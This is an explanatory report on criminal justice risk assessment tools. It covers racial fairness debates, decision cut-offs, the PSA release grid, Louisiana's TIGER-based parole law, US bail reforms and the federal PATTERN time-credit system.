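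The averages don't show how the difference between groups varied by score. At a non-violent score of 20, the odds of reoffending were about 1.7 times as high for Black offenders as for white offenders with the same score, but at a score of 60 they were only about 1.1 times as high. On the violence scale, Black offenders with scores above about 50 appear to have reoffended less often than white offenders with the same score, though the exact score at which this begins is uncertain. About 15% of Black offenders scored above 50. The complaint that scores were too high may therefore have been true of the Black offenders with the highest violence scores, who could be harmed most by an inflated score.

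These comparisons all use proven reoffending, which depends on whom the police catch and prosecutors charge. Moore lists three possible reasons for the higher rates among minority offenders, but could not separate them with the available data: their behaviour may really differ, cautious probation staff may score their dynamic factors leniently, or they may be prosecuted more readily. Using a separate non-violent formula for each minority group improved ranking accuracy by at most 0.01, and the researchers thought the gaps were too small to justify adding ethnicity to the formula. Newer tools have not fully removed the problem, since Craik and colleagues found that the serious-violence formula still scored some ethnic groups too low in 2018.

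### What fairness should require

In *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues distinguish at least six kinds of fairness and describe the trade-offs between them. In debates about criminal justice, people mostly defend one of five positions.

Some want *equal calibration*, so that a score of 30% means the same risk in every group. If it doesn't, an official has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their race, which most people want to avoid. But a biased tool can easily be calibrated. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how a designer could favour one group by ignoring information about its members, and compares this to redlining, the old practice of judging borrowers by their neighbourhood. Suppose a favoured group of 1,000 contains 100 people with a 75% risk and 900 with a 25% risk. If the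 tool scores them all at 30%, it is perfectly calibrated for that group, but with a cut-off of 40% it flags none of the 100 higher-risk people.

Supporters of *equal error rates* focus on the people harmed by wrong predictions. Suppose every flagged defendant in Broward County had gone to jail for 12 months and everyone else had gone free. Among defendants who were not going to be rearrested, Black defendants would have spent an average of about 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants, by Chouldechova's formula.

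But a group's error rates also depend on which of its members police arrest. Suppose police arrest another 500 harmless people from group A for trivial offences, and the tool gives them all low scores. The false positive rate in group A falls from 40% to 20%. By this measure the system has become fairer, even though the tool still wrongly flags the same 200 people and 500 more harmless people have been arrested. A difference in error rates is therefore better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof that a tool is biased.

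A third view is that courts should apply *one cut-off for all*, because two people who pose the same danger should get the same decision. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) used the Broward County data to show that departing from a single cut-off to meet other definitions of fairness can substantially reduce public safety. The argument for a single cut-off is persuasive if the score measures danger, but if it measures the chance of arrest, the same cut-off can treat equally dangerous people differently. In the earlier example of two districts with equal offending but unequal policing, a cut-off of 10% would flag a typical person in the heavily policed district (average score 15%) but not in the other (7.5%).

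*Group-specific cut-offs* could correct for bias in arrest data or bring error rates closer together. Chouldechova thinks they may sometimes be the best option, because letting the positive predictive value (PPV) differ a little between groups allows much more even error rates. But two defendants with identical records could then get different decisions because of their race, which would invite a constitutional challenge in the United States. The right adjustment would also be hard to set, because nobody knows exactly how far arrest rates misstate offending, or whether they do so equally for burglary and drug possession.

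The last position is to *rely less on prediction*. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the legal scholar Sandra Mayson argues that any forecast uses the past to estimate the future, so in an unequal society it will reproduce the inequality. If Black people have more arrests on record, a tool that predicts arrest well will give them higher scores, and adjusting the formula can shift the unfairness without removing its source. This is an objection to all four of the other positions. It applies just as much to a judge's hunch, so Mayson does not recommend going back to unaided judgement. She would rather have courts respond to a high score with support instead of detention where possible.

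In the remaining cases, a court must still decide whether to hold someone. A judge who refuses to look at a score is still predicting, and there is good reason to worry about judges' predictions as well.

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull studied judges' bail decisions in New York City. They wanted to compare Black and white defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be arrested again, but records show this misconduct only for released defendants, a problem known as selective labels. Because cases were assigned to judges almost at random, strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore trace how misconduct among released defendants changed as judges released more people. They extended that trend to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants of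 each race. They concluded that about two-thirds of the racial gap in release rates came from unequal treatment of Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

An algorithm would not necessarily have done better. A companion paper, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, tested a machine-learning model that had no information about race. The model recommended releasing white defendants about 8 percentage points more often than Black defendants with the same misconduct potential.

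These figures need careful interpretation because the method, like a false positive rate, compares people by how they would have behaved. When base rates differ between groups, even an honest, well-calibrated forecaster will usually show a gap on such a measure. The gap has real effects on the people it disadvantages, but it doesn't by itself show prejudice. The researchers found evidence that judges were racially biased and also used race as a guide to risk. The estimates also depend on the extrapolation, since no actual judge releases everyone.

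### Whether fairness costs accuracy

If a court flags fewer Black defendants to narrow the gap, it may release more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that researchers have exaggerated this effect because they measure it with the wrong outcome.

The researchers trained models on the Broward County data and compared the most accurate one with one constrained to label Black defendants and all other defendants low risk at about the same rate. The constrained model was much worse at predicting the recorded outcome. Its accuracy was 31% lower for Black defendants and 4.5% lower for everyone else. The researchers then compared the two models' errors with later rearrests.

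| | Most accurate model | Constrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants wrongly flagged | 63 | 2 |
| Black reoffenders missed | 107 | 250 |
| Other defendants wrongly flagged | 27 | 1 |
| Other reoffenders missed | 124 | 171 |

(In this part of the article the missed reoffenders are called false positives, because a low-risk label counts as the positive result.)

On the usual view, making the scores fairer means accepting the 190 additional missed reoffenders. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that courts want to prevent violence, but the data record any new arrest, however minor, and police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. A model trained on those arrests will overstate the danger that Black defendants pose. Lowering their scores makes the model worse at predicting arrest but could make it better at predicting violence.

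This is a good objection to treating every missed rearrest as a public danger, but it doesn't show that the constraint does no harm. Equal flagging rates would be the right correction if the groups committed violence equally often, but Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say that reliable figures on who commits crimes do not exist. The constrained model also missed 47 more reoffenders among the other defendants, whose arrest rates are not thought to be inflated in the same way. Since it wrongly flagged only three people, it was probably flagging very few people of any race, which a higher cut-off would also achieve. A more direct test would be to check both models against new charges for violence, which the Broward County records also contain.

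Their other main claim is that standard models amplify racial bias. Three statistical methods for isolating the effect of race found a gap of 12% to 19% between Black people and otherwise similar people. The gap is hard to interpret because the article describes it in one place as a difference in risk scores and in another as a difference in reoffending rates. Like Chouldechova's adjusted odds, the estimate can also reflect relevant factors missing from the data.

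Black people were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high-risk label in the original data, and 2.7 times as likely in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on those data. Biased records may contribute to this increase, but a cut-off can widen a gap without them. If everyone in one group had a 55% risk and everyone in another had a 45% risk, a cut-off of 50% would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, even though every score was correct.

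## From score to decision: risk bands, cut-offs and binding rules

If a well-calibrated tool gives Daniel a 30% chance of reoffending, a judge knows how often people with his score reoffend. Somebody still has to decide whether that risk is high enough to detain him, and more data about reoffending can't settle that. Usually an agency decides this by sorting scores into named bands and then attaching an action to each band.

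### Bands and cut-offs

The same risk label can stand for very different probabilities on different scales. In England and Wales, a score on OGRS3, which predicts any proven reoffending, counts as low up to 49%. A score on the RSR, which covers serious violent and sexual offences, counts as high from 6.9%. This makes some sense, since a 7% chance of a serious assault may worry a probation officer more than a 45% chance of shoplifting. But an official who sees only that one man is rated "high" and another "low" could easily assume that the first is more likely to return to court, when he may be much less likely to.

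Bands also discard information. The RSR's high band groups a man scored at 7% with a man scored at 30%. Its lower edge separates a man scored at 6.8% from one scored at 7.0%, although that difference is smaller than the RSR's average error in the 2024 revalidation.

The illustrative regression formula gave Daniel a 40% chance of reoffending. A cut-off of 33% would flag him, but a cut-off of 50% would not. In the English test of OxRec, lowering the cut-off from 50% to 40% would flag about 445 more of the 1,770 people in the study. Of those additional people, roughly 215 had a violent reoffence on record and 230 did not. Whether the lower cut-off is an improvement depends on how bad it is to miss someone who reoffends violently compared with flagging someone who does not.

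### Putting a price on each error

Let *p* be the chance that a person commits a crime if released. Call the cost of detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble c(FP), for false positive, and the cost of releasing someone who commits a crime c(FN), for false negative. Across many people with the same *p*, releasing them all costs p × c(FN) per person on average, and detaining them all costs (1 − p) × c(FP). Detention is the cheaper policy when

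p × c(FN) > (1 − p) × c(FP)

and the two policies cost the same at the cut-off

p* = c(FP) / [c(FP) + c(FN)]

Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to put a sum of money on either.

| A missed crime, compared with a needless detention | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as bad | 91% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| Twice as bad | 33% |
| Ten times as bad | 9% |

If a missed crime is twice as bad as a needless detention, the cut-off for detention is a risk of one third, so Daniel would be released if his risk were 30% and detained if it were 40%.

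The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the ratio of harms that a cut-off implies. The flags from the earlier tool for rare violence were right 13% of the time. A court that detains everyone in a group with a 13% risk is treating a missed violent offence as at least 6.7 times as bad as a needless detention (87 divided by 13). That may be justified, but an official who picks a cut-off is making a judgement about that ratio, whether or not anyone discussed it.

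The formula ignores the burden of detention on people who would have offended, even if the offence would have been as minor as shoplifting. Suppose detention imposes a burden *d* on everyone detained and prevents a harm *h* whenever the person would have offended. Detention is then worth it only if p × h is greater than *d*, so the cut-off is d/h. If a crime is still twice as bad as a detention, the cut-off rises from one third to one half. If the two are equally bad, it rises to 1, so detention would require certainty that the person would offend.

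It also assumes that the only choices are jail and unconditional release. Suppose detention imposes a burden of 1, the crime does a harm of 2, and a third option, supervision, imposes a burden of 0.1 and prevents half of the crimes. For someone whose risk is p, the expected burden and harm add up to 2p under release, 0.1 + p under supervision, and 1 under detention. Supervision is better than release once the risk passes 10%, and detention is better than supervision only above 90%. The numbers are invented, but any reasonably effective alternative to jail will raise the level of risk needed to justify jail. The formula also ignores the possibility that time in jail makes someone more likely to offend later.

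### The PSA's decision matrix

American courts that use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) often have a local grid, called a decision-making framework or release conditions matrix, that turns the PSA's two scaled scores into a recommended level of supervision. The grid below is invented but has the usual form. Level 1 means release with court date reminders, level 2 adds a monthly call with a pretrial officer, and level 3 means weekly visits and perhaps a curfew.

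| Missed-court score | New arrest: 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 3 | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | – | – | – | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The eleven blank cells are combinations of scores that the PSA's points can't produce. For example, someone who scores 1 for risk of missing court has no pending charge, conviction or missed hearing, so the only points they can get toward the new-arrest score are the two for being 22 or younger.

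Daniel scored 4 for missing court and 5 for a new arrest, so his cell is in the fourth row and fifth column, and the recommendation is level 3. Small changes in his file would move him around the grid:

- If the prosecutor had already dropped the theft case, his new-arrest score would fall to 4. He would move one cell to the left, to level 2.
- If he had turned up to last year's hearing, his missed-court score would fall to 3 and his new-arrest score would stay at 5. He would move one cell up, also to level 2.
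- If he had missed two hearings last year instead of one, he would score 5 and 6. He would move diagonally, but the recommendation would still be level 3.

The difference between levels 2 and 3 matters because weekly visits might make Daniel miss shifts at work, and if he skips a visit, he may have to go back before the judge.

The PSA's weights are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction sets its own grid. Typically a committee of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and pretrial officials draws it up, and they can consider how many supervising officers they have as well as how much risk they will accept. New Jersey's grid runs from release on a promise to return, through several levels of monitoring, to a recommendation against release, and for some serious charges it recommends against release whatever the scores. APPR, the body that helps courts adopt the PSA, treats the grid as a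 guide to conditions of release and leaves detention to a separate hearing. Two defendants with identical scores can therefore get quite different recommendations in different places, and a lawyer has to check the local grid as well as the points to see why.

### What risk could justify detention

In *Dangerous Defendants* (2018), Sandra Mayson asks what probability of crime could justify detaining someone who has not been convicted. American law sets no number. The Supreme Court upheld detention on grounds of danger in *United States v. Salerno* (1987), and the federal statute in that case requires clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect the public. That standard specifies how sure the judge must be, but not how high the risk must be. For example, a judge could be sure that a defendant has a 10% chance of committing a violent crime.

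Mayson compares the defendant with someone who has not been charged. Suppose Daniel has a neighbour with the same 30% risk who is not suspected of anything. The state can't jail the neighbour for being a 30% risk. Daniel's arrest may be evidence of how dangerous he is, but the 30% already reflects that evidence, and the law presumes him innocent of the burglary. Mayson concludes that the state needs as strong a reason to detain Daniel as it would to detain his neighbour.

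The charge gives the court a claim on Daniel that it has on nobody else. But that claim mostly concerns the risk that he will flee or threaten witnesses, which only a person facing trial has reason to do. It is less clear why the charge should make him more liable than others to detention over an unrelated future crime. Someone who thinks a 30% risk is far too low to detain the neighbour but high enough to detain Daniel is probably treating Daniel as guilty already.

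In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to put values on the two harms by asking people to choose between spending a given time in jail and being the victim of a given crime. The typical respondent thought a day in jail was about as bad as a burglary, and a month about as bad as a serious assault. If those answers are right, *d* and *h* are equal for a month's detention and a serious assault, so detaining someone for a month is worth it only if that person would otherwise almost certainly have committed a serious assault. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to detain.

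The choices were hypothetical, and many respondents probably had little idea what detention or assault is like. The comparison also leaves out the fear that a violent crime causes in people other than its victim. Still, the answers would have to be badly wrong to justify current practice. If flags are right 13% of the time, respondents would have to be understating the harm of an assault about sevenfold before a month's detention for everyone flagged prevented as much harm as it caused.

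### Information, recommendation or rule

A cut-off's importance depends on what officials may do with the score. They may treat it only as information, like the figure in a probation officer's report to an English court. Each judge then applies their own cut-off, which may differ from another judge's.

Under a grid like the PSA's, the score produces a recommendation that the official can override. The federal parole board's Salient Factor Score worked in much the same way. Such a system gives officials a common starting point but lets them depart from it when they know an important fact that the score leaves out, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. How often officials override the recommendation is an empirical question that this report takes up later.

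When a score is binding, officials cannot depart from it. The case for such a rule is that it is consistent and takes few resources to apply, and that officials might use discretion badly. But the rule also makes the tool's errors final, including those about people who score only a point or two over the cut-off. Using a score as a binding rule may therefore require a better tool than using it to inform an official's decision.

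### TIGER's first uses

Louisiana's TIGER (Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry) began as an aid to officials and later became a binding rule. The state corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, as part of a 2014 initiative to help states shrink their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create it, told ProPublica that it was meant to "treat criminal thinking". Prisons would identify the people most likely to reoffend and give them addiction counselling, therapy and job training.

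TIGER was used for parole as well as treatment. LSU's own account of the project, *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), describes the score as a guide to parole decisions from 2018 onwards. Andrew Hundley, who had received a life sentence for a murder he committed at 15, had already won parole in 2016, partly because of a low TIGER score calculated for the hearing. Students at LSU's law clinic later cited low scores on behalf of other prisoners. In those years TIGER's developers presented it as a way of getting people out of prison.

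The researchers built TIGER from 15 years of records on more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons. One of them describes a newer set of formulas, for particular offences and for men and women separately, as logistic regressions. According to LSU, TIGER is right at least 80% of the time, compared with 62% for the 13-question checklist it replaced. About 42% to 47% of people returned to prison within five years, so if that was the outcome TIGER predicted, a prediction that nobody would return would have been right more than half the time. TIGER looks like a real improvement on that. But an overall accuracy rate combines two kinds of error, wrongly rating people as risky and wrongly rating them as safe, and the first is the one that matters to a prisoner hoping for parole.

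Most of the facts behind the risk score are static. ProPublica lists a prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. The score does not take into account anything he does in prison to reform himself.

### Louisiana's 2024 parole law

Before 2024, Louisiana's statute made a low-risk rating one of several conditions for parole by majority vote, as the amended text in the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) shows. A prisoner who did not meet one of these conditions could still get parole if the panel was unanimous.

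The new law, in force since 1 August 2024, requires a unanimous panel and a low-risk rating. The prisoner must also have gone three years without a major disciplinary offence (previously one) and completed any required treatment and classes. A companion law abolished parole for almost everyone who commits a crime after that date, so these conditions apply mainly to people who committed their crimes earlier.

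The rating must come from "a validated risk assessment instrument" that the corrections secretary approves. The law requires a "low" rating but doesn't specify TIGER or a score, so the department decides which scores count as low. A technical revision to TIGER's cut-off could therefore make hundreds of prisoners eligible or ineligible for parole without a vote by legislators.

About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating when ProPublica and the local outlet Verite News investigated the law in April 2025. Some were already ineligible for parole for other reasons. Seven national experts told the reporters that no other state used scores to automatically rule out parole for large parts of its prison population.

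Calvin Alexander, one of those affected, was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before his hearing, prison officials wrote that his moderate rating made him ineligible. This was partly because he had once broken parole on a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

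In 2021 Alonzo Allen went before the parole board with the same rating as Alexander and a similar record. A prison warden praised his progress, one member asked whether the tool might be wrong about him, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, working as a truck driver, and had kept to the terms of his parole. His success doesn't show that the rating was wrong, because many people at moderate risk never reoffend. But the board was able to consider the warden's evidence about Allen, while the law prevented it from hearing any evidence about Alexander.

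A low rating doesn't guarantee release, even though a moderate one guarantees refusal. For example, in July 2025 a three-member panel considered the case of Tyrone Charles, 53, who had spent three decades in prison for an armed robbery he committed at 20. One member voted against release, which was enough to keep him in prison.

### Efficiency and the Constitution

Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the bill, defended it as a way to make the system more efficient. He said so many prisoners with no realistic chance were applying that the board was not giving priority to those who most deserved release. But the board held 1,270 hearings in 2016 and only 763 in 2023, which doesn't fit this explanation well. The queue could still have grown if the board had slowed down. Even then, the board could have dealt with the queue by hearing low-risk prisoners first and the others afterwards, without excluding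 anyone.

Governor Jeff Landry, who pushed for the changes, argued more broadly that early release sends unreformed criminals back to commit more crimes. According to the corrections department's 2023 figures, reported by ProPublica, 22.2% of people released on parole returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3% of those released at the end of their sentences. This gap somewhat overstates the benefit of parole, because a board that picks the safest candidates would get a lower rate even if supervision did nothing. But it does suggest that the old board, which could release people with moderate ratings, was not choosing recklessly.

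Several legal scholars told ProPublica that the law may violate the United States Constitution, which forbids laws that increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, one of the scholars, argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, so removing it because of a score that the prisoner can't lower makes the sentence harsher. About half of the prisoners who got a hearing before 2024 were paroled, so the hearing Alexander lost was worth something. The state could still answer that parole was always at the board's discretion and that he lost only a hearing he might well have failed.

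### Why paroles fell

Paroles dropped from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect. The risk scores explain only part of this drop. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' scores. If it had granted parole in half of those cases, as it used to do, about eight more prisoners would have been released each month. The true effect is probably larger, because some prisoners with higher ratings were presumably never scheduled for a hearing.

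The board also became much less willing to release the people it heard. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Louisiana's Justice Reinvestment Reforms 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026) shows that hearings fell from 763 in 2023 to 340 in 2024 and the grant rate fell from 50% to 20%. At the 2023 rate, the 340 hearings would have produced 170 paroles instead of 68. Excluding riskier prisoners should, if anything, have raised the grant rate. It more likely fell because of the unanimity rule and the board's new membership, since Landry has appointed five of the seven members.

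The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists 114 paroles from 391 hearings in 2025, up from 71 out of 343 in 2024. The board paroled 185 people in Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before. By 2025 the law allowed ordinary hearings only for prisoners with low risk ratings, and the board turned down seven in ten of them.

The board attributes part of the decline to a rise since 2012 in the share of prisoners convicted of violent offences. But according to the corrections department, that share fell from 63.7% at the end of 2023 to 62.9% a year later, just as paroles collapsed. The board also points to a 2017 reform that made many more people eligible, most of whom have since left. This explains the gradual fall in hearings before 2024 better than the sudden one afterwards.

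### Exceptions since 2025

In June 2025 the legislature set up a special parole panel for prisoners whom the federal government wants to deport, and exempted it from the low-risk requirement. According to ProPublica, the panel released nine men to immigration officials that August after considering each case for a few minutes, although only one was eligible for parole. One had served less than two years of a 13-year sentence for negligent homicide and obstruction of justice. The board's director said that parole for deportation is fundamentally different from release into the community. Even if that is so, deportation doesn't lower anyone's chance of reoffending, and a local prosecutor worried that some of the men would soon be back.

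Lawmakers have softened the abolition of parole in one other way, by recently passing a bill to restore medical parole, according to *Louisiana's tough-on-crime policies stand to cost public millions more* (Webster and Maldonado, 2026). A prisoner with a moderate rating can also ask for a commutation, which shortens the sentence but requires four votes from the Board of Pardons and the governor's approval. The board expects more applications as parole becomes harder to get.

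Most prisoners with higher ratings will still be released. Of 12,822 releases in 2024, 11,268 were automatic, under rules that take time off a sentence for good behaviour, and only 120 were on discretionary parole. In the 2025 financial year, the board began reviewing prisoners who can't apply for parole because of their scores but are due for automatic release. It assesses their risks and needs and decides whether extra supervision conditions might help them after release, which is close to what TIGER's developers originally intended.

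## Uses in the United States

Louisiana is unusual in making a score binding. Most judges and parole boards may depart from a score. Whether they see one depends on the state, the stage of the case and often the county.

The main national counts of pretrial tools are undated. *National Landscape*, by the campaign project Mapping Pretrial Injustice, reports a tool in at least one county in almost every state. The project's *Where are Risk Assessments Being Used* reports that 11 entire states, and 178 counties in other states, use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), COMPAS, or a point scale first developed in Virginia or Ohio. Its *National Tools* adds 49 counties, across 22 states, that have local tools. Only a minority of a state's counties may use a tool. In a 2023 survey described in *Pretrial Risk Assessments in North Carolina*, 18 of the state's 100 counties reported using a risk assessment.

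Federal prisons had scored 141,209 people for risk by the end of 2024, more than 90% of the federal prison population, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026).

### From money bail to risk-based release

Under money bail, a judge sets an amount, and the defendant goes home if he can pay it or pay a bail bond company a fee, often 10%, to guarantee it. A dangerous defendant with money can therefore leave jail while a harmless one without money stays. Connecticut still relies heavily on this system. Whiting (2026) reports in *9 years after bail reform, pretrial detention rates remain the same* that the median bail there is $50,000 and that 62% of the state's pretrial detainees spend more than a month in jail.

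In 1976, Kentucky banned commercial bail bonds and created a state agency to interview defendants and advise judges. A 2011 law requires judges to consider a risk assessment and directs them to release low-risk defendants without upfront payment. Judges still decide which defendants are low-risk, and money bail remains legal. Kentucky adopted the Public Safety Assessment statewide in 2013.

A study of New Jersey's jails in 2012 found that 12% of the people inside were there because they could not pay bail of $2,500 or less. The state's constitution also guaranteed bail to almost everyone, so to detain defendants they thought dangerous, judges had to set bail those defendants probably couldn't pay. In 2014 voters amended the constitution to let judges detain dangerous defendants without bail, and a companion law, in force since 2017, made money bail a last resort. Judges must consider the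 recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), and must explain in writing if they depart from it when releasing someone. To detain a defendant, the prosecutor must request a hearing and usually show by clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would be enough. The PSA score is part of the evidence at that hearing.

In 2018, California's legislature tried to give scores a larger role by passing SB 10, which would have abolished money bail and sorted most arrested people by risk. Low-risk people would have gone home without seeing a judge, and high-risk people would have stayed in jail at least until their first hearing. The bail bond industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, Proposition 25, and in November 2020 about 56% of voters rejected the law. Opponents also included Human Rights Watch, which feared that the scores would keep more people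 in jail.

California courts kept using risk scores even though SB 10 never took effect. California Courts' *Pretrial Release* lists validation studies of four pretrial tools used in the state's pilot counties. The state's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that judges may not detain people solely because they cannot afford bail.

Illinois abolished cash bail in September 2023 without making release depend on a score. The law presumes that every defendant can go free before trial. A prosecutor seeking detention must file a petition, usually in a case involving a listed serious charge, and prove the danger or the risk of flight by clear and convincing evidence. Judges may use a validated tool to help choose conditions of release, but a score can't be the only reason for detention. The defence is entitled to see the scoring system and challenge its validity.

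### Why civil rights groups changed their minds

Some reformers saw risk scores as an alternative to money bail that could get poor people out of jail. The American Civil Liberties Union's New Jersey branch supported that state's reform. By 2018, however, more than 100 organisations had signed a statement, led by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, opposing pretrial risk tools. They argued that scores based on arrest records reflect unequal policing, and that a "high risk" label encourages judges to detain people, most of whom would have stayed out of trouble. In 2020 the Pretrial Justice Institute, which had promoted the tools for years, also withdrew its support.

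Supporters and opponents of risk-assessment tools are partly comparing them with different alternatives. A score may well improve on a fixed schedule of bail amounts or a judge's intuition. But the groups that turned against the tools had come to want a system in which the law releases nearly everyone and courts hold full hearings for the few whom prosecutors want to detain. Compared with that system, a score can be one more reason to keep someone in jail.

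Supporters reply that judges will go on making predictions with or without a tool. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends in *10 Practical Ways to Improve State Bail Systems* (2026) that states require a validated assessment at the first bail decision, in place of schedules that set bail by the charge alone. Jail or pretrial staff could then release people in routine cases before a judge is available. The institute opposes using a score as the sole basis for detention and wants each tool retested regularly on the local population. NAPSA, the association of pretrial services agencies, also supports locally validated tools but wants them to be transparent and not-for-profit, which rules out COMPAS.

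Critics also say that risk scores lead courts to release too many people. Law360's *Bail Reform's Surge Puts New Spin On Old Fears Of Bias* describes a lawsuit by June Rodgers, whose son was allegedly shot by a man whom New Jersey had released days earlier after assessing him with the PSA. She sued the foundation that created the tool, and the courts eventually dismissed the case. One such crime doesn't prove that a score was wrong, but the public sees it, while no one can observe whether a detained person would have been harmless if released.

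### Bail changes since 2025

Recent changes have mostly moved back towards cash bail and detention. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to list places that had largely ended cash bail for dangerous crimes, and told federal agencies to identify funding they could withhold from those places. In a second order, he sought to keep more defendants in custody in Washington, D.C., where courts have released most defendants without money bail for decades.

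In November 2025, Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail for certain violent felonies if prosecutors prove that release would endanger the public or that the defendant would probably not return to court. North Carolina passed Iryna's Law after police charged a man on pretrial release with murdering a passenger on a Charlotte train. Since December 2025, the law has barred release on a written promise to appear alone and made release harder for people who are charged with violent crimes or have several recent convictions.

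These two laws rely mainly on the charge, the criminal record and the evidence at a hearing. They don't forbid risk scores, but they limit the cases in which a low score could lead to release. By contrast, R Street advised in October 2026 that courts rely less on the charge.

### PATTERN: from items to a band

In federal prisons, a risk score can affect a prisoner's release date. The First Step Act of 2018 required a risk tool with four bands, and the Justice Department built PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), a set of point scales. Each prisoner gets two scores. The general score predicts any return to federal prison or new arrest, excluding most traffic offences, within three years of release. The violent score predicts an arrest for violence. Men and women have separate scales. The table gives the men's points from the National Institute of Justice's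 *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

| Item | General score | Violent score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0 (over 60) to 35 (under 26) | 0 to 20 |
| Criminal history | 0 to 40 | 0 to 15 |
| Past escapes | 0 to 9 | 0 to 6 |
| Past violence | 0 to 7 | 0 to 14 |
| Current offence is violent | 5 | 7 |
| Sex offence conviction | 2 | – |
| Misconduct in prison (three items) | 0 to 9 | 0 to 9 |
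| Refusing to pay restitution or support | 2 | – |
| School certificate, or studying for one | −2 or −1 | −2 or −1 |
| No drug problem, or completed treatment | −6 to −2 | −3 to −1 |
| Programmes completed | −12 to 0 | −4 to 0 |
| Work programmes completed | −2 to 0 | −2 to 0 |

Suppose Daniel is in federal prison for a post office burglary that staff don't class as violent. He gets 35 points for his age and 16 for his criminal history. He loses 6 because he has no drug problem, so his general score is 45. His violent score is 20 + 6 − 3 = 23. The next table shows the bands for men and the share of men in each band who reoffended within three years.

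| Band | General score | Any reoffending | Violent score | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −22 to 5 | 9.6% | −11 to 7 | 1.5% |
| Low | 6 to 39 | 31.4% | 8 to 24 | 10.3% |
| Medium | 40 to 54 | 58.9% | 25 to 31 | 21.1% |
| High | 55 to 109 | 77.5% | 32 to 71 | 38.7% |

Daniel's violent score is low but his general score is medium. The higher band applies, so the prison treats him as medium risk. At the end of 2024, 55% of assessed federal prisoners were in the minimum or low band, 19% were medium and 26% were high, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics. Women were much more likely than men to be in the lower two bands (83% compared with 53%).

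### From a band to an earlier exit

Prisoners can earn time credits unless their offence disqualifies them, as many violent and sexual offences do. They earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days, or 15 if they stay in the minimum or low risk band for two assessments in a row. The Act ties credits to taking part in programmes, but GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by the audit agency of Congress, found that prisoners can earn them without attending any. They generally keep earning credits unless, for example, they refuse a recommended programme or are placed in disciplinary segregation.

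The first 365 days of credit make supervised release, which is supervision in the community after a prison term, start earlier. Any further credit moves a prisoner to a halfway house or home confinement sooner.

The band matters most when a prisoner tries to use the credits. Over 720 days, Daniel would earn 360 days at the higher rate and 240 at the basic rate. But in the medium band he could use them only if he petitioned the warden and won approval. He would have to show that he is not a danger, is unlikely to reoffend and has made a real effort to lower his risk. The second condition is hard to meet when 59% of men in his band reoffend. Between February 2023 and February 2025, the Bureau of Prisons approved 36 of 304 petitions, all from medium-risk prisoners. About 25,000 people in the medium and high bands were eligible to earn credits at the end of 2024.

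Daniel needs to lose six points to reach the low band. A school certificate would take off two points and two qualifying programmes another six, bringing his score to 37. Or he could wait until he turns 26, when his age points fall by seven. A fight would add five points at first, enough to move a score of 37 back into the medium band. Staff rescore prisoners every six months, or every three months in their last year.

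Prisoners may struggle to find programmes that lower their risk scores. GAO found that only 10 of the 48 main programmes and one of 73 other activities do so. Of the 16 prisoners whose files it examined, 10 had waited more than two years for at least one programme. The Federal Bureau of Prisons tells staff in *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives* (2026) to consider a high or medium risk band, release dates and time on the waiting list when they allocate places.

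A low band doesn't guarantee that the credits will count in full. GAO studied 29,934 people who could have moved to a halfway house or home confinement between April and December 2024. The Bureau failed to apply all the credits of 71% of them, which staff blamed on heavy workloads and a shortage of beds. *Earned, Not Applied* (2026), from the campaigning site BOP Reform, estimates that unused credits cost about $93 million a year, with a range of $8 million to $313 million because the Bureau doesn't publish the number of unused days. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) set up a central office to oversee the credits.

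### Errors, racial gaps and the latest test

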